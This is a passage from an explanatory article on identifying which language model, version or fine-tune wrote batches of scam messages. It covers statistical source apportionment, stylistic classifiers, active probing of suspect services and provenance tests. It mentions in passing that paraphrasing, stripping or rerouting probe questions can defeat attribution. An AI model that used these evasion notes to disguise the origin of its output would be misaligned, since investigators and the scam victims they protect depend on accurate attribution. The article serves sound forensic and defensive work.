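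Lipton and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their upper limit on the squared error of the estimate grows with 1/σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix. This eigenvalue is zero when the matrix is not invertible. With equal numbers of test messages from each model, σ is 0.25 for the distinct models and 0.05 for the near-twins, which gives the same fivefold increase in error. The limit has one term for the number of test messages and another for the number of messages under investigation, so an investigator with a million scam messages but only fifty test messages from each model would still get a rough answer.

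More data cannot correct for a profile that has changed. Suppose the scammers' instructions make both models' messages two percentage points more likely to get the label "A" than they were in tests. An investigator would then estimate A's share at 34% instead of 30% with the distinct models, and at 50% with the near-twins, however large the batch. A small failure of premise 3 therefore causes a much larger error when premise 2 only just holds.

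It may be better to report such models together. *Identifiability-Aware Source Apportionment in City-Scale Advection-Diffusion Systems* (2026) describes an air-pollution method that recommends reporting sources as a group when their fingerprints are indistinguishable. If a third, quite different model had written some of the messages, the investigator could report a combined share for A and B. That figure could be precise even if the separate shares were not, because overestimating A's share means underestimating B's, and vice versa.

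### An unlisted model

So far, Models A and B have written everything. Suppose that a Model C, which is not on the investigator's list, wrote some of the messages, and that the classifier labels 60% of its messages "A". If *a*, *b* and *c* are the three shares, then

0.80a + 0.30b + 0.60c = 0.45

Since the shares add up to one, this simplifies to a = 0.30 − 0.60c. Every row of the table below fits the data exactly.

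| Model A | Model B | Model C | Messages labelled "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 0% | 45% |
| 15% | 60% | 25% | 45% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 45% |

Model A's share can be anything from zero to 30%. An investigator who assumed that the list was complete would report 30%, plus or minus 5 points, even though A might not have written any of the messages. The margin of error covers chance variation in the batch but not the possibility of Model C. Model B, however, must have written between 50% and 70% of the messages.

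Even these ranges depend on the 60% figure, which nobody could measure without knowing about Model C. Without that figure, Model A's share could be as high as 56%. If A had written more than that, its text alone would have produced more than 45% "A" labels (0.80 × 0.56 is about 0.45). Model B's share could be anywhere from zero to 79%.

*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) studies the general problem of estimating an unknown source's share of a mixture, given samples from the mixture and from the one other source in it. Without further assumptions, that share is not identifiable. Suppose Model A wrote 30% of the messages and an unknown source wrote the other 70%. If some of the unknown source's messages look exactly like A's, the same data are consistent with A having written 10%, or none at all.

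The data do determine the largest share the known source could have. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for it. For each kind of message, the formula divides its frequency in the batch by its frequency in the known model's output, and the lowest result is the largest possible share. With the two labels, Model A's results are 0.45 ÷ 0.80 = 0.56 and 0.55 ÷ 0.20 = 2.75, so the lowest is the 56% found above.

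Outputs can prove that a model is missing from the list, but they can't prove that the list is complete. An upper limit on the share of messages the listed models wrote also sets a lower limit on the share unlisted models wrote. If the classifier had labelled 85% of the messages "A", no mixture of Models A and B could explain it, since even A reaches only 80%. Unlisted models must then have written at least a quarter of the batch. But any figure between 30% and 80% is consistent with A and B alone, and also with Model C having written many of the messages.

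### Irreducibility

Blanchard and colleagues also state a condition under which the ceiling is the true share. The unknown source's output must not be a mixture that contains some of the known source's output. Later work, including *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), calls this condition *irreducibility*.

A tracer is enough to satisfy the condition. If 5% of Model A's messages contain an odd phrase that no other model ever produces, and the phrase appears in 1.5% of the batch, then Model A wrote 30% of the messages, whatever the other models are. The condition can also hold without a perfect tracer. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) notes that two bell curves with different averages can satisfy it even though they overlap everywhere, provided the known source's curve is at least as wide as the unknown source's. This is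 because, far enough out on one side, messages from the unknown source become vanishingly rare compared with those from the known source.

Language models are unlikely to meet the condition exactly. At each step a model gives every word fragment some probability, however small, so unless the software discards the least likely fragments, any model could in principle write any message. An approximate version may be good enough, and an equation from Zhu and colleagues shows what the approximation costs:

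ceiling = s + (1 − s)κ

Here *s* is the known model's true share, and κ is the largest fraction of the remaining messages that could be mistaken for its output. If *s* is 30% and κ is 10%, the ceiling is 37%, which is still a useful estimate. But if the other 70% came from a fine-tune of Model A that writes like the original four times out of five, κ is at least 80% and the ceiling is at least 86%. An investigator who treated the ceiling as the true share would attribute to Model A nearly three times as many messages as it wrote.

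Zhu and colleagues describe a similar failure in detecting nuclear material. The gamma rays from caesium-137 fall within the range of energies that background radiation also produces, so no energy is unique to the caesium.

The investigator also cannot test for irreducibility with the messages themselves. As Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) point out in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, the condition concerns the unknown source's output, which nobody has observed separately. Evidence for irreducibility must come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of which models and fine-tunes scammers can obtain.

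A small amount of outside information can replace the condition. Zhu and colleagues prove that the known source's share becomes identifiable if the investigator knows what fraction of just one kind of message came from that source. Suppose 40 of the 400 messages contain a particular phrase, and Model A's provider searches its logs and finds that the model wrote 24 of the 40. In tests, Model A uses the phrase in a fifth of its scam messages, so it wrote about 24 × 5 = 120 of the 400 messages, or 30%. The investigator doesn't need to know anything about the other models.

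With several listed models and one unlisted, the requirements are stricter. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, prove that there must be some kinds of message that the unlisted model never writes, and that the listed models' profiles must be linearly independent on those messages alone. They also construct a case in which this is not sufficient. Either of two stronger conditions is:

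- Each listed model has its own tracer, which neither the unlisted model nor any other listed one produces.
- The unlisted model never writes anything that a listed model might write, and the listed profiles are linearly independent.

The second condition might hold for a model that writes only in a language the others never use, but it probably wouldn't hold for a rival English-language chatbot. Garg and colleagues also found that estimating each known source's share separately and subtracting the total from 100% grossly underestimates the unknown source's share, because the errors accumulate. Their method, PULSE, first estimates the known sources' shares relative to each other, then estimates a single split between the known sources as a group and the unknown one.

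These results assume that the listed models' profiles do not change. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that if the known profiles also shift, the usual conditions no longer identify the unknown source's share. Another approach is to assume a mathematical form for how the unknown profile differs from the known ones. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this assumption to identify the shares even when the profiles overlap. The accuracy of the result then depends on how well the assumed form fits, and there is little reason to expect an unfamiliar language model to follow a convenient one.

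### When the profiles are unknown

Sometimes an investigator has no profiles, only several collections of messages with different mixtures of models. PMF deals with the equivalent problem in air pollution by *factorization*, which splits a table of measurements, Y, into a table of source activity, W, and a table of profiles, H, so that Y = WH. But for any invertible matrix M, the tables WM and M⁻¹H have the same product. Negative numbers rule out many of these alternatives, but usually many others remain.

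Suppose that two models wrote all the scam messages in thirty online forums, and that in each forum between 15% and 25% of those messages open with "I hope you are well". The data from all thirty forums would fit exactly if one model used the phrase in 10% of its messages and the other in 30%, but also if the rates were 15% and 35%. In a forum where the figure is 20%, the first pair of rates implies that each model wrote half the messages, while the second implies that the model that uses the phrase more wrote only a quarter.

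With more features, each forum becomes a point in space. If two models wrote the messages, the points lie on a straight line between the two models' profiles, and if three did, they lie inside a triangle with a profile at each corner. The data contain only the points, and triangles of many sizes could enclose them.

Jin, Spada and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Identification and Consistent Estimation of Source Apportionment*, prove that under two assumptions there is nevertheless only one answer. The quantity they identify is the fraction of each pollutant that comes from each source in the long run:

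φₖⱼ = μₖHₖⱼ / (μ₁H₁ⱼ + μ₂H₂ⱼ + … + μ_K H_Kⱼ)

Here Hₖⱼ is the amount of pollutant *j* in one unit of emissions from source *k*, μₖ is the source's average activity, and *K* is the number of sources. In the earlier example with two kinds of dust, φ for traffic and carbon was 94%. Jin and colleagues use this fraction because the data don't determine W and H separately. Doubling every number in a source's profile and halving its activity leaves both the data and φ unchanged. For the scam messages, φ would be the fraction of a phrase's uses that came from a particular model. If the investigator includes the number of messages as one of the measurements, φ for that measurement is the model's share of the messages.

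The first assumption is that the sources' activity is *stationary* and *ergodic*. Activity can rise and fall, but its statistical pattern stays the same, and averaging over a long enough record gives its true average. The theorem also covers regular cycles, such as heavier traffic at rush hour. The second assumption, *probabilistic separability*, is that each source sometimes makes up almost all of a sample. As the record grows, it must include samples that come ever closer to containing only that source, though the others need not fall to zero.

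Those nearly pure samples reveal the corners of the triangle. Jin and colleagues' method, GeomNMF, searches for the *K* points that enclose the largest volume, takes them as the profiles, and calculates the fractions from them. If no sample is nearly pure, the method puts the corners in the wrong place. Suppose that Model A uses the phrase in 30% of its messages and Model B in 10%, but that A's share ranges only from 20% to 80% across the forums. The phrase's frequency then ranges from 14% to 26%, and the method would take those two figures as the models' rates. If A's true average share were 30%, the method would estimate it at 17%.

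Jin and colleagues applied the method to particles in the air over central Greenland, using ten measurements on each of 2,025 days. They settled on six sources. Each supplied more than 80% of a sample on 0.1% to 0.8% of days, or roughly two to sixteen days in a 13-year record. This is encouraging but partly circular, because they calculated those percentages with profiles that the method had taken from the most extreme samples, so a source that never exceeded 80% could still appear to have done so.

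The Greenland data also show that a precise estimate can be misleading when the quantity is not identifiable. Jin and colleagues ran a standard factorization program twice, once with a penalty that favours smoother solutions and once without. The two sets of answers differed by far more than the margins of error estimated from the program's repeated runs. Each solution was stable, but the program reached one or the other depending on a setting that the data could not determine.

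Even under both assumptions, the analysis doesn't name the sources, just as PMF doesn't, and the theorem assumes their number is known. For Greenland, Jin and colleagues compared five-source and six-source solutions and chose six, partly because the top source for each element was more stable and partly because the result made more chemical sense. Experts know what sea salt and smelter smoke contain, but they have no comparable knowledge of which writing habits occur together in a language model.

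### Where one model might dominate

To meet the separability condition, an investigator would need at least one collection of messages for each model in the mixture, with almost all of the messages in it written by that model. Such a collection might come from a forum where nearly everyone uses the same free chatbot, an app that offers only one model, or a day when a rival service was down. An investigator who knew which model dominated a forum could also measure that model's profile from the forum's messages. Because these are real scam messages, the profile might suit the other forums better than one from laboratory tests.

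Stationarity is harder to defend because companies release new models and retire old ones, and each release permanently changes who uses which model. An investigator could restrict the analysis to a few weeks without a major release, but would then have fewer messages and a lower chance of finding a nearly pure collection.

Roberts, Mani and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning under Latent Label Shift*, offer an alternative that relies on tracers instead of nearly pure collections. They show that the shares in each collection are identifiable, again without names for the sources, on three conditions:

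- There are at least as many collections as sources.
- The shares vary enough between collections, so that the table of shares has full rank.
- Each source has some kind of output that no other source produces.

As in PMF, things that rise and fall together are grouped together. Roberts and colleagues compare their method to topic modelling, which discovers the subjects of a set of documents from the words that tend to occur together.

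The method assumes that only the sources differ from one collection to another, but scam forums also differ in the kinds of scam they contain. If romance scams dominate one forum and fake invoices another, the investigator may find a romance factor and an invoice factor, even if a single model wrote everything. The theorem of Jin and colleagues does not rule out this error, because a type of scam can dominate a forum just as a model can. One precaution is to compare only messages from the same type of scam.

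Kanamori and colleagues replace the tracers with the easier-to-check condition that two features vary independently within each source's output. A mixture of several sources usually lacks this property, because a message with one source's typical greeting is also likely to have its typical length. Their method looks for combinations of the collections in which the dependence disappears, then tests those combinations on data it has not used. A failed test shows that something is wrong, but passing does not prove that the hidden sources have the assumed property. Their experiments used artificial data and blood cell measurements, and the features of a model's prose may be too closely connected for the condition to hold.

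### Single answers and ranges

The table lists what unlimited messages would determine, provided that each model's profile holds steady and nobody alters the outputs.

| Question | What the investigator has | What the data would fix |
|---|---|---|
| What share did each version write? | A complete list, with linearly independent profiles | One share for each version |
| What share came through each provider of the same model? | One profile that fits both providers | Only their combined share |
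| What share did Model A write, if other models may be missing from the list? | Model A's profile | A ceiling for Model A |
| What share did each model write in each forum? | No profiles, but a tracer for every model | One set of shares, without the models' names |
| Which model wrote this message? | All the profiles and shares | A probability, unless the message contains a tracer |

A range can become much narrower when the investigator adds another kind of evidence. Outputs set an upper limit on a listed model's share, and a provider's records can add a lower limit. Suppose Model A's provider finds 60 of the 400 messages in its logs. Model A then wrote at least 15% of them. If the investigator has since tested Model C and confirmed the 60% figure, the labels still limit A's share to 30%, so it is between 15% and 30%. Model C's share is then at most 25%, and Model B's is at least 60%, even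 though B's provider has not opened its records.

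## Telling models, versions and fine-tunes apart by their outputs

Most of the calculations so far have taken the models' profiles as given. They work only if the candidate models write differently from one another (premise 2) and each writes for the scammers much as it does in tests (premise 3). Researchers can check both premises by running the models themselves, so that they know which one produced each text.

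### How an attribution classifier works

In the standard experiment, researchers send the same prompts to every candidate model, train a classifier on most of the responses, and count how often it picks the right model for the rest. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 responses each from 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and set aside 1,000 per system for testing. They built their classifier from a program that turns a text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers representing its content and style, and trained it until the numbers separated the five systems. The classifier identified the source of 97.1% of the test responses, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

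To find out which regularities mattered, the team removed some of them and retrained the classifier. With the words of each response in random order, it was right 88.9% of the time. With only the formatting left (headings, bold type, bullet points), it was right 73.1% of the time. Shuffling the letters cut accuracy to 39.1%. A much simpler classifier, which used only the frequencies of single words and pairs of words, reached 85.5%. For example, ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "such as", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". The profile made from "I hope you are well" is therefore a reasonable simplification of the real one, which combines thousands of small differences in frequency.

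Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, ran a similar experiment with newer models, one from each of eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. They sent each model 799 prompts and divided the evidence in the responses into four groups:

- **Layout:** length, headings, lists, punctuation and repetition.
- **Grammar and vocabulary:** sequences of parts of speech, variety of words, and use of pronouns and connectives.
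- **Word choice:** the frequencies of particular words, pairs of words and short strings of letters.
- **Meaning:** an embedding of the whole response.

They also altered the responses in two ways. *Stripping* removed up to 15 words from each end, then all formatting, capitals and punctuation. *Paraphrasing* used GPT-4o mini to reword the whole response while keeping its meaning and approximate length. The table gives the classifier's accuracy. Random guessing would score 12.5%.

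| Evidence used | Raw text | Stripped | Paraphrased | Paraphrased and stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 52% | 26% | 48% | 23% |
| Grammar and vocabulary | 61% | 50% | 53% | 42% |
| Word choice | 80% | 68% | 68% | 54% |
| Meaning | 66% | 51% | 58% | 42% |
| All four | 81% | 67% | 72% | 56% |

Word choice alone does nearly as well as all four groups together. Removing punctuation and formatting lowers the score in the "meaning" row, so the embedding must contain some style as well as meaning.

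The 81% is lower than the 97.1% partly because there were eight candidates instead of five. Modarres and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on about 640 responses per model. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 per model and found that accuracy kept rising until they had about that many. An investigator who paid for more test outputs could probably do better than 81%.

### Rewritten and shortened text

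A classifier that is right 56% of the time after paraphrasing and stripping is wrong about nearly half the texts. Sun and colleagues reported much smaller losses, with 91.4% accuracy after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarising. But they trained each classifier on responses that a language model had rewritten in the same way. Investigators rarely know how a scammer altered a message before sending it, so they would have to guess which kind of rewriting to train on.

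The length of the text also affects accuracy, and many scam messages are shorter than 50 words. Modarres and colleagues paraphrased and stripped responses of at least 400 words, then gave the classifier only part of each one. It was about 22% accurate with 50 words from the beginning or middle and about 27% accurate with 50 words from the end, compared with about 50% for the full response.

Unaltered text can reveal more in less space. For the five chat systems, the first word fragment of a reply was enough to identify the source with about 50% accuracy. But the opening word is often something like "Certainly!", which a scammer would delete before sending the rest to a victim.

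### Different prompts, tasks and languages

A profile is useful only if it holds for prompts the investigator did not test. When Modarres and colleagues trained the classifier on three collections of prompts and tested it on a fourth, average accuracy fell only from 81% to 76%. The type of task affected accuracy far more than the change of collection did.

| Task | Accuracy (chance 12.5%) |
|---|---|
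| Argument or advice | 95% |
| Creative writing | 88% |
| Explanation | 85% |
| Combining several source notes | 39% |
| Rewriting a supplied passage | 36% |

In the last two tasks the prompt supplies most of the content, leaving the model fewer choices in which its habits could show. The loss was also uneven. The classifier recognised 75% of Claude Haiku 4.5's rewritten passages but only 12.5% of GPT-4.1's, which is no better than chance. (Each of these figures comes from 40 responses.)

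Such differences could badly distort an estimate of shares. The classifier recognised 67.5% of GPT-4.1's explanations but only 15% of its texts combining source notes. If an investigator built the confusion matrix from explanations and used it to correct results for texts combining source notes, the corrected estimate would be less than a quarter of GPT-4.1's true share, not counting other models' texts mistaken for GPT-4.1's. Test prompts should therefore resemble what the scammers asked for. A model has much more freedom when inventing a sympathetic life story than when tidying the English of a script that has worked before.

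*Beyond Via* (2026) also examines rewriting, using academic abstracts that different models had polished. Its classifiers told two models apart with 80–90% accuracy, but accuracy was about 60% with four candidates. The classifiers also fairly often misclassified human writing as a model's, which would matter if the scammers wrote some of the messages themselves.

Recovering the prompt, perhaps from a seized laptop, could help. Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight models' responses to a prompt and subtracted that average from each embedding, which removes the similarities due to the prompt. Accuracy rose to 49% for rewriting and 53% for combining notes. An investigator who recovered the prompt could do something similar by giving it to every candidate model.

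Fingerprints exist in other languages but carry over poorly between them. Classifiers trained and tested on the same language were 86% accurate for Persian and 84% for Chinese. Those trained on one language and tested on another averaged 33%, ranging from 20% (Persian to English) to 39% (English to Chinese). These cross-language classifiers could not use word choice, the strongest evidence, because it does not transfer between languages. To attribute scam messages in Persian, an investigator needs test outputs in Persian.

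### Computer code

Code can reveal which model wrote it, even though programming languages have strict rules and easy problems often have a standard solution. In *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen solve 2,869 programming exercises in C, Go, Java and Python. On exercises kept out of training, their classifier picked the right model for 93% of the programs without comments (notes in ordinary language that explain what code does) and 98% of those with them, compared with 25% by chance.

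The method estimates what the models' solutions to the same exercise have in common and subtracts it, leaving habits such as Claude's longer variable names. On Java this raised accuracy only from 92.65% to 93.17%, so attribution worked nearly as well without the subtraction. Programs for harder exercises were usually a little easier to attribute than those for easy ones, which fits the pattern in prose that models are easier to tell apart when they have more freedom in what they write.

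Comments also helped the classifier generalize to a programming language it hadn't been trained on. When trained on the other three languages and tested on Python, it was 70% accurate without comments and 93% with them. However, these programs were short, complete and unedited. Malicious code from a real incident may combine the work of several models and several people, and someone may have deleted the comments.

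### Single responses and aggregate profiles

Source apportionment works on batches, so it matters what an investigator measures about a batch. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Żatuchin, 2026) compared two approaches on the same set of answers from five systems, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok. The questions covered gifts, companies' reputations and the leading brands in various industries. A classifier that used short strings of letters from the first 800 characters of each answer identified the system 97.84% of the time. Accuracy barely changed when brand names were hidden (97.72%), and was 95.79% with layout statistics alone.

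The second approach summarised groups of answers by their content, such as how many brands they named, how often the same brands recurred and how positive the tone was. These profiles identified which of four systems had produced a group of answers 67% of the time when the training data included the same kind of question. They failed when the topic changed. A classifier trained to tell Gemini from GPT-5.2 on groups of answers about industries misattributed all 22 groups of answers about gifts. This was probably because Gemini named far more brands than GPT-5.2 in gift answers (an average of 8.41 versus 0.94) but fewer in industry answers (3.01 versus 3.91). Classifiers that used single answers still averaged about 90% accuracy for the same two systems when the topic changed in the same way.

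The failure came from features that depended on the topic. An investigator can avoid it by labelling messages one at a time and then correcting the count with a confusion matrix. Comparing a feature such as the average amount of money requested would be much riskier, because that probably depends more on the type of scam than on the model.

A classifier can misattribute even single answers when the software around the model changes. Żatuchin held back one set of answers that a different script had collected with web search switched on. The classifier recognised all 120 of Perplexity's answers in this set and none of Grok's 120. The version of Grok may also have differed, since nobody had recorded it for the earlier gift questions. Either way, the classifier had learned to recognise Grok in a particular configuration, and an investigator has probably never tested the configuration used by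 a scam bot.

### From families to versions and fine-tunes

Most experiments so far compare models from different companies. The differences between models in the same family are much smaller. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers to choose between two related models, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B (two sizes) | 61% |
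| Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B (two sizes) | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and its 0731 release | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Mistral Small 24B and Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 94% |

Results for the six possible pairs of Llama models ranged from 61% to 72%, and fell to between 55% and 60% after paraphrasing and stripping. The two Mistral models show that version numbers don't predict which pairs will be hard to tell apart, so an investigator has to test the particular candidates.

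A weak classifier can still identify the model if many messages come from the same one. Suppose an account sent 101 messages, all written by the same model, either Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.1 70B, and the classifier labels each one correctly with 61% probability. If its errors are independent, the label it gives most often will be correct about 99% of the time. If the messages have been paraphrased and stripped, that label will be correct only about 83% of the time. The calculation does not apply to a batch that mixes the two versions, where the similarity of their profiles magnifies errors in the estimated shares. It also fails if the scammers' prompts make one version write more like the other, since extra messages cannot correct for a changed profile.

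Developers often create a small model by *distillation*, training a "student" to imitate a larger "teacher". Modarres and colleagues could still distinguish a Llama student from its teacher 75% of the time, a Gemma student 78% of the time and a Mistral student 99.6% of the time. Paraphrasing and stripping reduced the three figures to 66%, 63% and 83%.

To test how small a change a classifier can detect, the team fine-tuned one Llama and one Qwen model on mathematics problems using LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. They then made versions of each model with 5%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the correction added, and had every version answer the same general prompts. Versions with more of the correction were easier to distinguish from the original. Averaged over all strengths, classifiers using one group of evidence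 at a time distinguished them with 58–60% accuracy for Llama and 68–70% for Qwen. Accuracy was only 51–53% for Llama and 55–57% for Qwen when distinguishing neighbouring strengths from each other.

Settings that leave the weights unchanged are even harder to detect. One such setting is *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Sun and colleagues tried to identify which of five temperatures a model was using and were right 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This supports premise 3, since a scammer who changes the temperature hardly disturbs the fingerprint.

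These results support naming a model's *family* from a few hundred words of freely written text, if the true family is among the candidates. Naming the *version* from a single message is usually little better than an informed guess, though a large batch from one author can be enough. For a *fine-tune*, the evidence shows only that an investigator with test outputs from both models can tell a substantially changed model from its original.

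### Questioning a suspect service

All of these methods are *passive*, because they use whatever text the investigator already has. If the suspect model still answers messages, the investigator can choose what to ask it. A reseller's API allows this, and so may a scam account that replies automatically.

Asking a model its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, found that OpenChat 3.5 identified itself as ChatGPT and Qwen2-7B gave its name as DeepMind. Such mistakes usually arise because developers train models on other models' outputs, but a system prompt can also supply a false name. *LLMmap* instead uses questions that different models answer differently, but that the same model answers similarly whatever its instructions. Harmful requests work well because models refuse in characteristic ways. Questions about ethics and messages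 that mix languages also work well. Even "Who created you?" is useful as one question among several, because a model's wrong answers can also be distinctive.

The team chose eight questions from about 50 candidates. They trained a classifier on answers from simulated applications with varied system prompts, temperatures and supporting software. From only eight answers, it identified which of 42 model versions was behind an application with over 95% accuracy. Passive methods usually make much coarser distinctions. A service that recognised the questions could evade the test by sending them to a different model.

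In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) used questions that would be harder to recognise. He asked 165 models for a random number, colour, animal, city or coin flip, and recorded only the one-word answer. Models are bad at answering randomly, and each is skewed towards different answers. Asked 30 times for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53.

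To compare two models' answers to a question, he used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ P(x) log₂[P(x) / M(x)] + ½ Σₓ Q(x) log₂[Q(x) / M(x)]

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the frequencies with which the two models give answer *x*, and M(x) is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the two models give each answer with the same frequency and 1 if they have no answers in common. A model that always outputs 42 scores 0.31 against one that outputs 42 half the time and 47 the other half. Across ten tasks in four languages, the typical distance was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models.

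These distances are most useful for checking a claimed identity. With all 40 combinations of task and language, Bruckner could set a threshold that wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, the error rate was 10.6%. An investigator with no particular suspect would get about 12 false matches on average when comparing an unidentified service with all 165 models at the 7.3% threshold. Assigning each model to the family of its nearest neighbour was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

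The company running a model also affected its answers. The typical distance between two providers' copies of the same model was 0.227, and ten of the 34 pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner notes that innocent causes such as updated weights or *quantization* (storing the weights less precisely to save money) could explain these differences.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) introduced a more direct check on a service. The tester compares responses from the service with responses from a trusted copy of the advertised model, and calculates whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same distribution. According to Bruckner, the paper found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models did not match the developer's own weights. A mismatch does not reveal what the service is running instead, so *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combined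 the test with the eight-question method in a study of unofficial resellers. Both methods raised doubts about one reseller's supposed GPT-4o mini and GPT-5. Passing the equality test does not prove that a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts that the tester sampled.

Active tests identify only the model a service is running at the time of the test. That may not be the model that wrote a message last month, because providers can replace a model without changing its name. An investigator who finds a live scam bot should question it promptly and save its answers.

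### Does a fine-tune count as the same source?

Whether two models count as the same source depends on the level of attribution. Llama 3.1 and a fine-tune of it are the same source at the level of the family, but different sources at the level of the fine-tune. The fine-tune may also have a different provider, which matters to someone looking for logs. Someone who has found a dangerous flaw in Llama 3.1 cares about the family, because models derived from it may have inherited the flaw.

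Distilled copies are harder to identify, because a model can descend from another by starting from its weights or by learning from its outputs. Sun and colleagues tested these separately. They first fine-tuned a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT conversations, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, with chance at 50%. They then fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's responses and the other on Gemma's, and the classifier could distinguish the copies 98.9% of the time. An output fingerprint may therefore depend more on the text a model most recently learned from than on the weights it started with.

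Comparing outputs can identify even the wrong model family. Bruckner found that one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model, so an investigator who relied on that fingerprint would name the wrong family. The method placed some other descendants correctly, including a Deep Cogito model whose nearest neighbours were all versions of DeepSeek, the model it started from.

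### Testing whether one model descends from another

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether a suspect model descends from a possible parent by giving both the same random, unpredictable fragments of text and counting how often they continue with the same word fragment. It also counts how often the suspect agrees with *control models*, which have similar abilities but are not the suspect's ancestors. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 620 and with the closest control on 480. The gap of 14 percentage points is more than six times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. The method reports descent only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent more often than with every control, by a statistically significant margin. The more controls there are, the stronger the evidence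 must be.

On more than 600 public models, 90–95% of the relationships the method reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. However, the models were small, with at most four billion weights, and none of their developers was trying to hide anything. The significance test can establish that the suspect resembles one model more than it resembles the controls, but this doesn't prove that one was derived from the other, because similar training data may also make two models alike. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that independently trained models can resemble each other more than a real descendant resembles its parent.

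Their own test avoids this problem by using the order of the training data. A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has written over, leaving traces of the older text. Language models similarly retain faint traces of the order in which they saw their training examples, because they remember recent ones slightly better. Developers normally shuffle the examples at random, so an unrelated model has no reason to favour those that came late in another model's training, even if it learned from the same texts. The test statistic is

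φ = ρ(log μ(xᵢ), tᵢ)

where μ(xᵢ) is the probability that the suspect model gives to training example *i*, tᵢ is that example's position in the original training, and ρ is a rank correlation, which measures how far the two rise together.

The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over enough examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families whose developers publish their training data. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was at most about one in a hundred million. The test also exposed an error in the records of Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model. Its documentation said that duplicates had been removed from the training data, but the order of what it had memorized matched the version with the duplicates left in.

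Kuditipudi and colleagues also devised two tests for cases in which the investigator has only text. One checks whether the phrases that the text shares with the training data come disproportionately from late in training. In an experiment with Pythia, 640,000 word fragments gave no clear result, and the evidence became reasonably consistent only at about 1.3 million. The 400 scam messages might contain 20,000. They suggest using this test on a larger scale to estimate what fraction of the text on a social media platform came from a particular model, which would be source apportionment without a stylistic profile.

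The other test needs much less text but far more preparation. The developer repeats the last part of the model's training several times with the examples in a different order, then checks whether the suspect text is more probable under the original model than under these near-copies. With OLMo 2, a model with seven billion weights, 640 tokens (words or parts of words) typically gave a result that chance would produce about once in 700 tries, though results varied widely. The test is best suited to an unmodified model, because in experiments with tiny models it stopped working once someone had fine-tuned the original on about 1% as much data as its main training had used.

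*Stemma* (2026) needs only text from the suspect service, but it requires the possible parent model's probabilities for each next word fragment. It also assumes that nobody has adapted the service to evade the test. The table compares what the other methods require.

| Method | Access to the suspect | What else the investigator needs | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for ordinary outputs | Text only | Test outputs from every candidate | A few hundred words, or many shorter texts |
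| Eight chosen questions | Ability to send prompts | Answers from known models | Eight answers |
| One-word answers | Ability to send prompts | A trusted copy of the claimed model | About 120 to 600 answers |
| Model equality testing | Ability to send prompts | A trusted copy of the claimed model | A sample of full responses from each |
| Counting agreements | Ability to send prompts | The possible parent and control models | One word fragment per prompt |
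| Training order, by questioning | Ability to send prompts, preferably with probabilities returned | The training data in order | 100,000 word fragments for Pythia, 5 million for OLMo |
| Training order, by shared phrases | Text only | The training data in order | More than a million word fragments |
| Training order, by retraining | Text only | The training data, and the means to repeat part of the training | A few hundred word fragments |

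For most commercial models, only the developer has the training data and knows its order. To use the last three methods, an outside investigator would have to persuade the developer to run the test or disclose part of the data, such as the order in which the model saw Wikipedia articles. An investigator who has only the scam messages can use only the first method, which is the most likely to give a wrong answer when a fine-tune was trained on another model's outputs.

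## Watermarks and signed records of origin

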